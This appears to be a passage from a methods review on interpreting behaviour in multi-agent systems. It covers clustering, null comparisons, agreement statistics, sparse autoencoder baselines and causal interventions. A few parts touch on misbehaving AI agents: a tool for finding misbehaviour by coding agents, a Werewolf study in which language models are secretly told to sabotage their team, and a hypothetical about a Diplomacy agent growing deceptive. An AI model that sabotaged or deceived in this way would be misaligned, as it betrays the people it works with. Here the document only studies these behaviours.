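With $n = 10$ games per condition, $t$ is 2.06 and $p$ is between 0.05 and 0.07, depending on whether the test allows for unequal spreads. With $n = 20$, $t$ is 2.91 and $p$ is 0.006, as reported. Either there were 40 games and the description is wrong, or somebody entered the total of 20 as the number in each condition. The appendix includes the full prompt but not the number of games. If there were only 20, the result is borderline and needs repeating.

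The effect also varied a lot. If the scores with the longer prompt followed a bell curve, about a quarter of them would have been below the average for the standard prompt.

Even a clear improvement would not show that the SAE pipeline caused it. The paper describes all ten behaviours as Meta-Features, but the last two, a focus on Germany and calculated risk-taking, match hypotheses from the summaries. The prompt also contains 30 passages, many of them fluent diplomatic messages, and the untrained model may have benefited from imitating these regardless of the headings. Some passages fit their headings poorly. For instance, the first example of a reciprocal exchange reaffirms an alliance with Russia but offers nothing in return.

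Comparing this prompt with one that has the same passages under no headings would show whether the hypotheses matter. Removing one behaviour at a time would show which hypotheses matter. The experiment suggests that the advice and examples together can help a new player, but it does not show which behaviours made the trained agent better.

### Explaining agents that don't use language

Language models can also describe agents whose actions are only movements. *From Actions to Words* used language models to summarise whole policies, in the hope that they would find patterns in recorded play and explain them in words people understand. But a language model can predict what a sensible agent would do, and may describe that instead of what the agent did.

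Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, showed that using a language model to explain an agent's behaviour can go badly wrong. In their simulated rescue task, an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Under a "Rescue" policy, the engineer removes rubble as soon as it finds any. Under a "Search" policy, it explores every room first. The researchers wrote these policies, so they knew the correct explanation for every action. They picked moments when both policies would take the same action and asked GPT-4 to explain it.

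In 20 moments when the agent was following the Search policy, GPT-4 never identified the strategy correctly, even when it was given examples of the agent's earlier states and actions. It assumed that the agent was trying to rescue people. Language models are far stronger now and might do better. But this kind of assumption does the most harm when the strategy is one that people would not expect, such as riding a box across the floor, and analysts of multi-agent play are often looking for such strategies.

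Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem by training a decision tree to imitate the policy. A decision tree picks an action through a series of simple questions, such as "Is room 3 unexplored?" For each action, the program extracts the questions and answers that led to it and gives them to the language model. If the questions were only about unexplored rooms and not about rubble, the agent is probably exploring. With this information, GPT-4 identified the Search strategy in 90% of the same ambiguous moments, but it named the specific goal in only 35%.

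To train the tree, the researchers repeatedly let it act, checked what the original policy would do in the situations the tree reached, and added those situations and actions to the training data. The analyst must therefore be able to query the policy, so recordings alone are not enough. The method also needs inputs like "room 3 is unexplored" instead of raw images. And because the tree only imitates the policy, the conditions it tests may not be the ones that affect the original network's actions.

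In a study with 29 people, the odds of correctly predicting the agent's next move were about 4 times as high with these explanations as with none, and 14 times as high as with explanations based on examples of states and actions. This implies that people did worse with the example-based explanations than with no explanation. Yet they showed no significant preference between the two kinds of explanation. In interviews, some said that an explanation that didn't fit the agent's strategy could still be valid for another agent.

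The participants also could not reliably spot invented facts. As with the Diplomacy experts, asking people which descriptions they found helpful was a poor way to find out which ones helped. Prediction is a better test, and an analyst can run it on new recordings before relying on a description.

### Clustering what agents write

A more direct approach is to turn each piece of text into a vector and cluster the vectors, much as Jaderberg and colleagues clustered segments of capture the flag. But text about the same subject ends up close together whatever the agents are doing. *Hodoscope* (2026), a tool for finding misbehaviour by coding agents, deals with this by having a language model summarise each action first. Two agents that search for a function in different programs then both get a summary like "search for relevant function definition", so their vectors are close together.

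A map of text can also miss differences that are clear in the agents' choices. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 language models in 38 games. It turned 10,000 passages of reasoning into vectors based on word frequencies and measured how well the vectors separated by the company that made the model. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when groups overlap completely, was 0.001. But the models' choices differed, more so in games about cooperation than in games about competition. Word frequencies probably reflect which game a passage is about more than how the model plays it, so an analyst should compare the agents within each game.

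The opposite mistake is to find clusters that reflect the agents' instructions. Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026), in *Even More Deception*, had language models play Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify the werewolves hidden among them. In each game, they secretly told one player to help its team, survive at any cost, or sabotage its team. When they clustered that player's private reasoning, the clusters mostly matched these objectives, but its public messages overlapped heavily across objectives.

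The researchers read the three passages closest to each cluster's centre and used them to name its strategy, such as villagers lying low to survive. Three passages are little evidence for such a claim, and central ones are the least likely to show variety within a cluster. The player's instructions also stated its objective, so its reasoning may repeat their wording. If so, the clustering could succeed without detecting any difference in strategy. Clustering the passages again without the sentences that restate the objective would be an easy check.

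Stronger evidence comes from counting the players' secret actions at night. Each night the Doctor can protect one player from the werewolves. With the model Qwen 3.5, Doctors who were trying to help their team protected themselves 5.7% of the time, compared with 38% for those who cared only about surviving. This is an ordinary expert-defined statistic, and it doesn't depend on whether the Doctor's words match its intentions.

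### From themes to tests

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, went further and tested the themes they found. They gave two copies of a language model half of a puzzle each, then compared their score with that of one copy that had the whole puzzle. The pairs usually did worse. Language models wrote 700 descriptions of what went wrong, and the researchers clustered these into 16 themes and arranged them in four stages:

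| Stage | What a failing pair does |
|---|---|
| Grounding | States facts that neither agent was given |
| Querying | Doesn't ask the partner for missing facts |
| Integration | Commits to an answer without combining both halves |
| Re-derivation | Accepts the partner's answer without working it out again |

The four stages come partly from an existing theory of human conversation, so another group might have divided the same 16 themes differently. But the researchers then had a language model check every conversation, including the successful ones, for each problem. Checking the successes matters because a habit that is just as common in them can't explain the failures. All four problems were more common in failures.

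They also added one instruction for each stage to the agents' prompt, which closed a substantial part of the gap. When they removed the instructions one at a time, they found that the most important one depended on the type of puzzle. Yan and colleagues could have learned much more from their Diplomacy prompt by using the same procedure.

Researchers have automated the whole process for larger collections. In *TerraLingua* (2026), language-model agents gather food, reproduce and leave written artefacts for later generations, and a separate language model, called the AI Anthropologist, annotates the agents, groups and artefacts. It works only from the logs and never affects the simulation.

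The grounded-theory pipeline of Lu and colleagues uses three language models. The first labels what happens at each point in a trajectory and attaches a short quotation as evidence. The second groups the labels from a batch of trajectories into categories. The third compares each category with a running codebook, then adds it, merges it with an existing category or splits an existing one. The process ends when two consecutive batches add hardly any new categories.

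The patterns missing from the human-written lists included an agent that announces a change of plan but never carries it out. A label for bad planning or bad execution would not describe this properly, because the plan was fine and the agent's only mistake was to continue as before.

The stopping rule is less reliable for rare behaviour, because two small batches in a row can easily miss a strategy that appears in only 1% of trajectories. The pipeline also merges new categories with old ones whenever they seem compatible, so a strange strategy may be put in an existing category. An analyst looking for a strategy like box surfing should read the quotations that fit their category worst, and keep sampling after the codebook has stopped growing.

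## Testing whether the clusters are real

K-means returns as many clusters as the analyst requests, whether or not the data contain any. Suppose an agent stops at uniformly random points along a corridor. With K = 4, the algorithm cuts the corridor into four equal stretches, which account for $1 - 1/4^2$, or about 94%, of the variance in the agent's stopping position. An analyst could easily give the stretches sensible names, from "gives up early" to "reaches the far end", even though the agent doesn't have four behaviours.

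### Comparing with data that have no clusters

One safeguard, called a null comparison, is to run the same analysis on artificial data that has no clusters. For the corridor, the analyst would generate evenly spread positions. If four clusters account for 95% of the variance in her recordings and 94% in the artificial data, she has almost no evidence of separate behaviours. With several measurements per episode, she could draw points from a single Gaussian cloud with the same averages and correlations as her recordings. If the clusters account for more of the variance in her recordings than in any of 99 such datasets, the chance of that happening without real clusters is 1 in 100. Within-cluster distances like those reported for MOHBA need the same comparison.

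To test joint behaviour, she can shuffle the recordings. The two rescue robots chose different tasks in 90% of episodes. If she pairs robot 1's choice in each episode with robot 2's choice from another episode picked at random, the choices differ only about half the time. The shuffle doesn't change how often each robot chooses each task, so the drop from 90% must come from breaking some link between their choices.

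When the recordings come from many training runs, what the test measures depends on which episodes the researcher mixes. Suppose that in one run agent 0 always goes to circle A and agent 1 to circle B, and in another run they do the reverse. Mixing episodes across runs breaks up these pairs of agents, so it tests whether each pair settled on a convention. Mixing episodes only within a run tests whether agents adjust to each other from one episode to the next. It changes nothing in this example, because within a run each agent always goes to the same circle.

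Null comparisons also help when an algorithm tests many candidates. Yan and colleagues correlated about 262,000 SAE features with the batch number across 900 Diplomacy games. Even if no feature were related to training and all the games were independent, the strongest correlation would be around 0.15 by chance. But games from the same batch come from the same version of the agent, so they are not independent. A fair test would therefore shuffle whole batches, and with only 25 batches, chance correlations can be much larger.

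### Repeating the analysis

The analyst can also check whether she gets the same clusters with another random seed, another K or other features. Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so she needs a score that depends only on which trajectories end up together. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) compares two groupings by looking at every pair of trajectories:

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{S - E}{\frac{1}{2}(A + B) - E}, \qquad E = \frac{AB}{N}$$

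Here $N$ is the total number of pairs, $A$ is the number of pairs the first grouping puts together, $B$ is the number the second puts together, and $S$ is the number both put together. $E$ is the expected value of $S$ if the groupings were unrelated. Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

A high ARI across seeds is necessary, but it does not prove that the clusters are real. In the corridor, K-means with K = 4 makes nearly the same three cuts every time, so the ARI is close to 1 even though the clusters are meaningless. Changing K is a better test. With K = 5, all the cuts move, and the ARI between the four-cluster and five-cluster groupings is 0.57. If the data had four well-separated groups of equal size, a fifth cluster would usually split one of them and leave the others unchanged, giving an ARI of 0.91.

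The results of changing the features are harder to interpret. If "home-base defence" disappears when the analyst removes the feature for being in the home base, the behaviour may still be real, since the algorithm can't find what the input doesn't contain. But a cluster that appears with both hand-written features and raw positions is more convincing than one that appears only with a particular list of features.

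Part of a result can change with the seed without being noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same activations from the language model GPT-2, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as reappearing if another SAE had one with a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or hardly any. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a much lower figure from earlier work on another model, where separate runs shared 30% of their features.

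The features that hardly ever reappeared had little effect on GPT-2's predictions. But as a group they covered much the same region of the activations in every SAE, so the SAEs were dividing the same region differently. Clustering can likewise divide the same behaviours differently under different seeds. If a cluster vanishes under a new seed, the analyst should check where its trajectories went. If they are all in two neighbouring clusters, the behaviour is probably real and only the boundary is arbitrary.

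Repeating the analysis on smaller samples shows which categories researchers would miss with less data. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed attempts by teams of language models into 17 broad categories and 26 detailed labels. Random samples of 50 failures contained all the broad categories but, on average, only 80.8% of the detailed labels. With 500 failures, the figure was still only 95.4%. A sample can therefore include every broad category and still miss rare behaviours.

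### New training runs, not just new episodes

An analyst might find a cluster in half of her episodes and confirm it in the other half. If both halves come from the same training runs, she has shown only that those particular agents keep doing the same thing. Even a cluster of 500 episodes is only one example of a strategy arising in training if they all come from a single run.

A better test is to fit the encoder and the clusters on, say, 40 of the 50 hill-climbing runs, freeze them, and assign the trajectories from the other ten runs to those clusters. The researcher should report how many runs each cluster appears in, as well as how many episodes. If most clusters appear in only one run, the algorithm may be grouping trajectories by small quirks of movement specific to each run.

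Failing to find a cluster in new runs doesn't prove that the cluster isn't real. If a strategy arises in one run in ten, there is a 35% chance that none of ten new runs will show it. Finding a cluster again in a few runs is also limited evidence. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), a study of trained teams of language models, repeated its diagnosis of "illusory coordination" over three training runs to check that it didn't depend on the seed. This is good practice, but a pattern that appears in three out of three runs could plausibly arise in as few as 37% of runs.

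### Comparing with human labels

If somebody has already labelled the trajectories, the ARI can measure how well the clusters match. Suppose there are four labelled policies with 100 trajectories each, and the algorithm merges two of them but separates the others perfectly. There are 79,800 pairs of trajectories. Each policy has 4,950 pairs, so the labels put 19,800 pairs together. The clusters keep all of these together and add the 10,000 pairs that mix the merged policies, for a total of 29,800. The expected overlap is 19,800 × 29,800 / 79,800, or about 7,394, so

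$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{19{,}800 - 7{,}394}{24{,}800 - 7{,}394} \approx 0.71$$

Without the adjustment, the labels and the clusters agree on 87% of pairs. This figure is higher mainly because most pairs come from different policies and are easy to keep apart.

The same score can describe very different results:

| What the algorithm does with the four policies | ARI |
|---|---|
| Merges two and separates the others | 0.71 |
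| Finds all four, but misplaces 12 of every 100 trajectories | 0.70 |
| Finds all four, and splits one into two groups of 50 | 0.91 |
| Finds all four, and separates four unusual trajectories from one | 0.99 |
| Reproduces the labels exactly | 1.00 |

In the first row, the algorithm has missed a distinction entirely, while in the second it has found every policy but made scattered mistakes. The analyst should therefore look at the table comparing labels with clusters as well as the score.

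The score also depends on the labels being correct. If the two merged policies are checkpoints that behave alike, merging them was right and the labels were too fine. Splitting a policy may also be right if the labels are too coarse. The four unusual trajectories in the fourth row might be the first examples of box surfing, yet an algorithm that overlooked them would have scored a perfect 1. Omidshafiei and colleagues compared their hide-and-seek clusters with existing labels, which is a reasonable check that a method can find known behaviour. But a cluster without a label may be a discovery or an error, and somebody has to watch its episodes and apply the other tests to find out which.

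### How far people agree

Human labels need testing too. The usual measure for two annotators is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of clips on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose each says that a strategy appears in 5% of clips. They would agree on 90.5% of clips even if their choices were unrelated, so 90.5% agreement gives a kappa of 0. Agreement on 97% gives 0.68.

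In studies of mice, agreement between labellers depends on what they are labelling. In *Who's the Boss?*, a study of dominance among male mice, kappa was 0.93 for a mouse's location, 0.76 for whether it was active or asleep and alone or in a group, and 0.71 for social behaviour. Of these categories, social behaviour is the closest to agents' joint behaviour.

Training and written definitions don't remove the differences between annotators. For *The Mouse Action Recognition System (MARS) software pipeline*, eight experienced annotators labelled attacks, mounting and close investigation in the same ten videos. Two annotators marked far longer episodes of some behaviours, and the researchers left those two out of the main analysis. The other six still disagreed about when a behaviour began, when investigation became an attack, and whether two bursts of a behaviour close together counted as one.

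At least ten months later, all eight annotators labelled two of the videos again. They agreed with their own earlier labels more than two different people agreed with each other in 91% of comparisons for attacks and 86% for close investigation. Much of the disagreement therefore came from lasting differences in how people define a behaviour, not from carelessness. These differences also affect algorithms, as classifiers trained on several people's labels were less accurate than those trained on a smaller set from one person. An ARI against one annotator's labels may therefore partly measure how well the algorithm matches that person's habits.

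Labels from a language model need the same scrutiny. Sun and colleagues used a language-model judge to label every conversation between paired agents, then annotated a sample of 100 again to validate its labels. An analyst who does this should calculate kappa separately for each kind of label, because a judge might be reliable about whether an agent asked its partner a question but unreliable about whether a claim had any basis.

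High agreement between observers can be misleading. The two observers in *Serotonin drives aggression and social behaviors of laboratory male mice* compared their scores, discussed the differences and adjusted until the scores were similar. This makes the labels consistent, but it is not evidence that two people would independently see the same behaviour. *JAX Animal Behavior System (JABS)*, a set of tools for analysing mouse behaviour, points out that people who agree on a label may rely on different features of the movement.

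Annotators should also work without knowing which result the analyst hopes for. In *Assessing the effect of compounds from plantar foot sweat, nesting material*, researchers gave the cages random numbers and watched them in random order, so the observers didn't know which treatment each mouse had received. The researchers couldn't hide the strain, because the mice had different coat colours. Similarly, an analyst can hide the checkpoint number of a recorded agent, but clumsy movement will often reveal that the agent is early in training.

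A researcher can hide the returns from herself until she has named the clusters. Otherwise, she may call two agents standing apart "division of labour" in a cluster with high returns and "failure to cooperate" in one with low returns. A good way to test the names is to have people who haven't seen the clusters use them to sort new clips.

### Predicting something else

A cluster is more credible if it predicts something the clustering algorithm didn't use, such as the return or the result against a new opponent. However, clusters that separate episodes from early and late in training will predict the return even if they contain no information about strategy. The analyst should test whether the clusters still predict the return among episodes from the same checkpoint.

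JABS proposes an outside test of this kind for choosing between experts' competing definitions of a behaviour. The better definition is the one for which more of the variation between mice is heritable. Trained agents have no genes, but an analyst could compare variation between training runs with variation between episodes of one run. If a behaviour varies as much within runs as between them, it is probably a response to circumstances rather than a convention the agents settled on in training.

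### Explanations that also fit random networks

An explanation can pass a prediction test without revealing anything a network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the activations of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of copies with randomized weights. They sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature from examples of text that activated it, then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted words in other examples had activated the feature.

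The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, but the gap between them was clearer for smaller models. In a control that gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared, the scores were close to chance.

A likely reason is that a random network still receives the same input whenever the same word appears. An SAE can then find a feature for the word "papers", which is easy to explain and predict. Features from the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few words, while those from the trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers. The average explanation score did not show this difference.

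Commenters in a GreaterWrong forum thread about these results made the same point and blamed the scoring method more than SAEs. One quoted an earlier experiment by the AI company Anthropic, whose researchers could make little sense of a random network's features except those for single words. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs can find more in trained networks than in random ones, and they cite work on chess in which trained networks gave much better results. Their warning may therefore apply more to agents that write, such as the Diplomacy players, than to agents that only move.

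In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the SAE instead of the network. They first tested four types of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Each type explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common, which suggests that SAEs may miss rare strategies.

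They then trained SAEs on the language model Gemma 2 while keeping parts of them at or near their random starting values. These are the results for one type of SAE:

| Version | Variance explained | Accuracy of the best single feature | Score for editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Feature directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Feature directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
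| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The second column of scores measures how well a single feature identifies a concept, such as the language of a text, where guessing scores 0.50. The last column measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without affecting others. On explanations, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90, and the version kept near its random start scored 0.88.

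Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the random baselines match trained SAEs is somewhat too strong. Their summary uses whichever baseline did best on each measure, and no single baseline matches trained SAEs on all of them. Fully trained SAEs were significantly better at explaining variance in all 30 comparisons, at identifying concepts in 21 and at editing in 20. With three seeds per version, a non-significant difference is weak evidence of equality.

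The version that stays near its random start can also learn a lot. Its directions can turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with almost any direction, while the similarity between unrelated directions in this model rarely exceeds 0.1. The fully random versions are a cleaner test, and they are clearly worse at editing.

Still, the gaps on some measures are small enough that they could be noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one unchanged SAE five times and calculated the smallest reliable difference between two single scores. This threshold was 0.016 for explanations and 0.035 for the accuracy of the best single feature. As a rough guide, the gap of 0.02 in explanation scores is just above the threshold, and the gap of 0.03 in accuracy between full training and random directions is below it.

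Random baselines sometimes score well below SAEs. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) studied a model of patients' disease histories and measured how well written rules could recover when each feature was active. The median score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.70 for the SAE and 0.22 for random directions. The network's own activations, cut off at a threshold, scored higher, at 0.75, but preserved far less of the original information. SAE features also outscored random directions in *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of clinical-trial prediction. Whether an SAE beats a random baseline evidently depends on the task, so researchers have to run the comparison each time.

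The equivalent check for behaviour clusters is to run recordings of untrained agents through the whole analysis. If a language model gives their random movements confident names such as "coordinated flanking", its names for the trained agents' clusters are not evidence of strategy.

### When one model proposes and judges

Heap and colleagues used one language model both to write explanations and to test them, and Korznikov and colleagues used two separate copies of the same model. Using the same model for both steps can make an evaluation circular. Suppose a model reads Diplomacy transcripts and, because the agent's messages grow friendlier, proposes that the agent becomes more deceptive. The same model then rates early and late games for deception, again treats friendliness as a sign of it, and confirms the hypothesis without anyone having checked whether the agent broke its promises.

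Using a language model to test descriptions written by a language model is only partly circular when the correct answer comes from another source. In the explanation tests, the SAE determines which words activated a feature, and in Yan and colleagues' test, the training log determines which excerpt came later. But two copies of a model may share associations that let one use a vague description written by the other, even if the description means little to a person. The hypotheses helped the Diplomacy volunteers less than they helped the language models.

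A judge from another company helps, but models trained on similar text can share a misreading. Disagreement between judges is more informative because it shows that the diagnosis depends on the judge. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing multi-agent systems, three additional judge models evaluated the same agent answers and sometimes disagreed about the detailed cause of a failure. A low score is also ambiguous. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that the quality of a feature is hard to separate from the quality of its explanation and of the model that evaluates it.

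The best way to test the deception hypothesis is to compare the moves the agent promised with the orders it submitted, in training runs that weren't used to form the hypothesis. If a language model has to judge the hypothesis, the analyst can also give it the opposite claim, that the agent becomes less deceptive, in a separate conversation. If the model confirms both claims, its judgments can't be used to test either one.

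## Finding out why agents behave as they do

A behaviour cluster can appear in every training run and predict which team wins without contributing to the win. Suppose an analyst has 100 capture-the-flag games from an early checkpoint and 100 from a late one. The early agents defend their base in 10 games and the late ones in 80. The early agents win 30% of their games and the late ones 70%, whether or not they defend. Across all 200 games, agents win 66% of the games in which they defend and 37% of the rest, but only because the late agents are better and also defend more.

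Comparing games from the same checkpoint removes this problem, but winning may still lead to defending, because a team that is already ahead may stay at home to protect its lead. To find out whether defending helps, the analyst has to intervene, for example by preventing the agents from defending and checking whether they win less often.

### Messages with no effect

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) give an example of a misleading pattern in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. Two agents saw a table of payoffs that changed every round, exchanged messages and then chose their actions. One agent's messages were a good guide to its own next action, so it seemed to be announcing its plans. When each agent had two possible actions, the link between messages and actions scored 0.202, where 0 means no link.

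The researchers then tried every possible message on the other agent and compared its action probabilities. The message made practically no difference in 89% of games with two actions and 99.9% of games with eight. They also trained new pairs of agents, replacing every message with a random one before the other agent received it. The link was still about as strong, at 0.198, so the messages' usefulness can't have caused it.

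The actual cause was the network's design. Each agent used the same layers to choose its messages and its actions, so the two became related by accident. When Lowe and colleagues gave agents a separate network for messages, the score fell to 0.028.

### What a researcher can change

| Change | Example | Question it can help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Impair an ability | Discard some of an agent's successful tags | Does it win because of its aim? |
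| Replace a teammate or opponent | Pair agents from separate training runs | Does it rely on a familiar partner's habits? |
| Change the environment | Remove the ramps from hide-and-seek | Do hiders behave differently without them? |
| Alter an observation | Hide an opponent from one agent | Is the agent responding to that opponent? |
| Change the reward and retrain | Pay agents to stay close together | Do they do better when they are close? |

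When researchers change a game to find out why agents behave as they do, it matters whether the agents can adapt to the change. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, set out a framework for causal questions about several agents, which are harder because each agent's strategy can depend on the others'. *Discovering Agents* (2022) explains a distinction from this work between pre-policy and post-policy interventions. A pre-policy intervention comes before the agents settle on their policies, so they can adapt to it. After a post-policy intervention, the agents keep their old policies even if these no longer make sense. For example, a researcher can remove the ramps from a game between trained agents to learn how those agents cope without them, or train new agents in a world without ramps to learn which strategies develop there.

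Replacing partners can rule out the kind of convention that the corridor robots learned. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) paired simulated drivers from five training runs with one another. The drivers did about as well with partners from other runs as with their own, so their success didn't depend on habits specific to one run. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), however, found that agents trained with two common methods depended on the procedure that had produced their training partners, even when tested with new partners.

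The effects of changing the reward are harder to interpret. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) tested whether agents failed to learn from each other because they were rarely close together. A bonus for proximity brought them together, but they earned less reward from the environment itself, so being close was evidently not enough. The bonus also gave the agents a second goal that competed with their original one, so the test doesn't show that proximity alone was harmful.

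Algorithms can do some of this work. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) randomly perturb a single agent's actions, record the effect on its return, and learn a simplified causal model from the results. *CausalXRL* (2026) learns causal graphs from recordings of one or more agents, but describes them as stand-ins for a policy's behaviour, not as accounts of its internal reasoning.

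### Was it the agents' aim?

Jaderberg and colleagues tested whether their capture-the-flag agents beat people because of better aim. The agents succeeded in 80% of their attempts to tag an opponent within range, compared with 48% for humans. In games against mid-level scripted bots, the researchers impaired the agents' accuracy by discarding some of their tags, without retraining the agents. As accuracy fell from 80% to 40%, the agents' probability of winning fell from 100% to 90%. At human-level accuracy, the agents still won more often than people did, so aim was only part of the explanation.

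Aim may account for more of the agents' advantage than their win rate indicates. An agent that wins every game can lose much of its advantage before it starts to lose games, so the margin of victory is more informative. With human-level accuracy, the agents' average lead in flag captures was comparable to that of human players. Testing them against stronger opponents would show more clearly how much aim matters.

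Reaction time is another possible explanation for the agents' wins. The agents took an average of 233 milliseconds to tag a nearby opponent after first seeing them, compared with 627 milliseconds for people. The researchers slowed the agents by discarding tags at random. Delays of up to 375 milliseconds didn't affect the win rate, but at 448 milliseconds it dropped to 85%. Discarding more tags didn't slow the agents any further, so nobody knows how they would have done at human speed.

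Jaderberg and colleagues point out that all these results are lower bounds, because the agents had no chance to adapt. An agent trained with poor aim might have learned to avoid fights.

### Why prey form groups

*Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (Mi, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined several kinds of intervention to find out why simulated prey gather in groups. Each agent can turn and accelerate, and observes the relative positions and orientations of up to six predators and six prey. When a predator touches a prey, the predator gains 1 point and the prey loses 1. All agents also receive a small penalty for moving. Agents are not rewarded for grouping, yet in a world without walls the prey drew together and faced the same way when predators were present.

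The researchers first used SHAP, which uses Shapley values to divide the credit for a network's output among its inputs. They applied it to observations from 50 prey over 500 steps. The nearest predator's position had the strongest effect on turning, while no input had much effect on acceleration.

They then checked these findings with interventions:

- They fixed the prey's acceleration at its maximum, and the prey still formed compact groups.
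- They retrained prey that could not observe their neighbours' orientation, and these still grouped and aligned.
- They retrained prey without the "relative position features", and coordination disappeared.

The first result is strong evidence that the prey don't need to control their speed to form groups. The second shows that prey can learn to group without observing which way their neighbours face, although the original prey may still have used this information. The third is less clear, because the paper doesn't specify whether the missing positions were those of predators, other prey or both. Prey that can't locate predators don't know which way to flee, and that alone could break up the groups.

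Mi and colleagues introduced the agent response map to connect individual decisions to group behaviour. A program places a virtual prey at each point in the world, works out what the prey would observe there, and records how the trained network would make it turn. The real agents can't see the virtual prey, so it doesn't affect them.

The maps show that the turning response changes sharply at the boundary of the predators' Voronoi diagram, which divides the world according to which predator is nearest. If predators are at positions 0 and 10 along a line, the boundary is at 5. A prey at 4 flees to the right and a prey at 6 flees to the left, so they meet near the middle even if they ignore each other.

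Measurements support this picture. The gradient of the map, which measures how abruptly the response changes from place to place, was about 40 near the boundary and below 5 elsewhere. When the predators stood still, the prey settled about 0.05 units from the boundary. The prey drifted away while the predators moved and returned after the predators stopped. This happened at all four ratios of predator to prey speed that the researchers tried.

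Mi and colleagues conclude that the boundary is the prey's "desired convergence target". That goes further than the evidence, because prey that simply turned away from the nearest predator might end up in the same place. The researchers compared their prey with three older swarming models, which settled about 0.10 from the boundary, but not with this rule. They also don't report the average distance for prey placed at random, which would help readers judge how close 0.05 is.

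In a walled world, the prey swirled in circles. To separate the effect of the walls from that of the predators, the researchers set the nearest predator's relative position to (0, 0) in every prey's observation. They intended this to place the predator exactly where the prey was. But the network also receives zeros when there are too few agents nearby to fill its list, so it may have responded as if there were no predator. The prey kept swirling, which fits the researchers' view that prey swirl to avoid the walls. However, each prey could still observe the others, so testing one prey on its own would better isolate the effect of the walls.

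### Which agent failed first

A researcher may also want to explain a single failure. If one agent makes a mistake, its teammates may react badly, so the first agent to show signs of trouble may not be the source. In *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) look for the source, which they call Patient-0, in two stages.

The first stage measures how fragile each agent's current decision is. If $a^*$ is the agent's preferred action given observation $o$, the cost $J(o) = -\log \pi(a^* \mid o)$ is low when the agent strongly prefers that action. The method changes the observation by a small amount $\eta$ and compares the new cost with a straight-line prediction:

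$$\mathcal{L}(\eta) = J(o+\eta) - \big(J(o) + \nabla J(o)\cdot\eta\big)$$

For example, if $J(o) = o^2$, $o = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the new value of $J$ is 1.21 and the predicted value is 1.20, a difference of 0.01. With ten times the curvature, the difference would be 0.1. A large difference means that a slight change in what the agent observes could disproportionately affect its decision. The first agent to go well outside its normal range is the suspect.

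The second stage checks whether a teammate caused the suspect's trouble. It uses the critic, a network that estimates an agent's future reward from the situation and everyone's actions. With the cost defined as minus this estimate, the method calculates

$$D_{ij} = g_{ij}^{\top} H_{ij}\, g_{ij}$$

where $g_{ij}$ is the gradient of agent $i$'s cost with respect to agent $j$'s action and $H_{ij}$ contains the second derivatives. If $D_{ij}$ is positive, the effect of $j$'s action on $i$ is accelerating. The algorithm traces these accelerating effects back from the suspect to the teammate that contributed most, then repeats the search from there. In one game, the researchers interfered with agent 3 from step 5 to step 8, but the first stage flagged agent 1 at step 7. The second stage correctly traced the problem to agent 3.

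The researchers tested the method on 500 episodes of Simple Spread, in which agents spread out to cover landmarks, and 100 episodes of a three-against-three StarCraft II battle. In each episode, they forced one agent to take the worst available action.

| Task | Training algorithm | First stage correct | Wrong suspects corrected | Correct after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | MADDPG | 95.7% | 66.9% | 98.6% |
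| Simple Spread, 3 agents | HATRPO | 99.1% | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | MADDPG | 88.1% | 40.1% | 92.8% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | HATRPO | 98.9% | 48.6% | 99.2% |
| StarCraft II | MADDPG | 84.0% | 70.8% | 88.2% |
| StarCraft II | HATRPO | 94.8% | 67.7% | 98.3% |

One row, for MADDPG in StarCraft II, doesn't add up. The first stage was wrong in 16% of cases, and correcting 70.8% of those would bring the total to about 95%, not the 88.2% reported. Perhaps the first stage sometimes flagged no agent, or the second stage overturned some correct answers.

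The study also lacks a simple baseline. Its first stage already requires access to each agent's policy, so an analyst could just look for the first agent to take an action that its own policy gives a very low probability. That might be enough to find an agent that somebody has forced to act badly.

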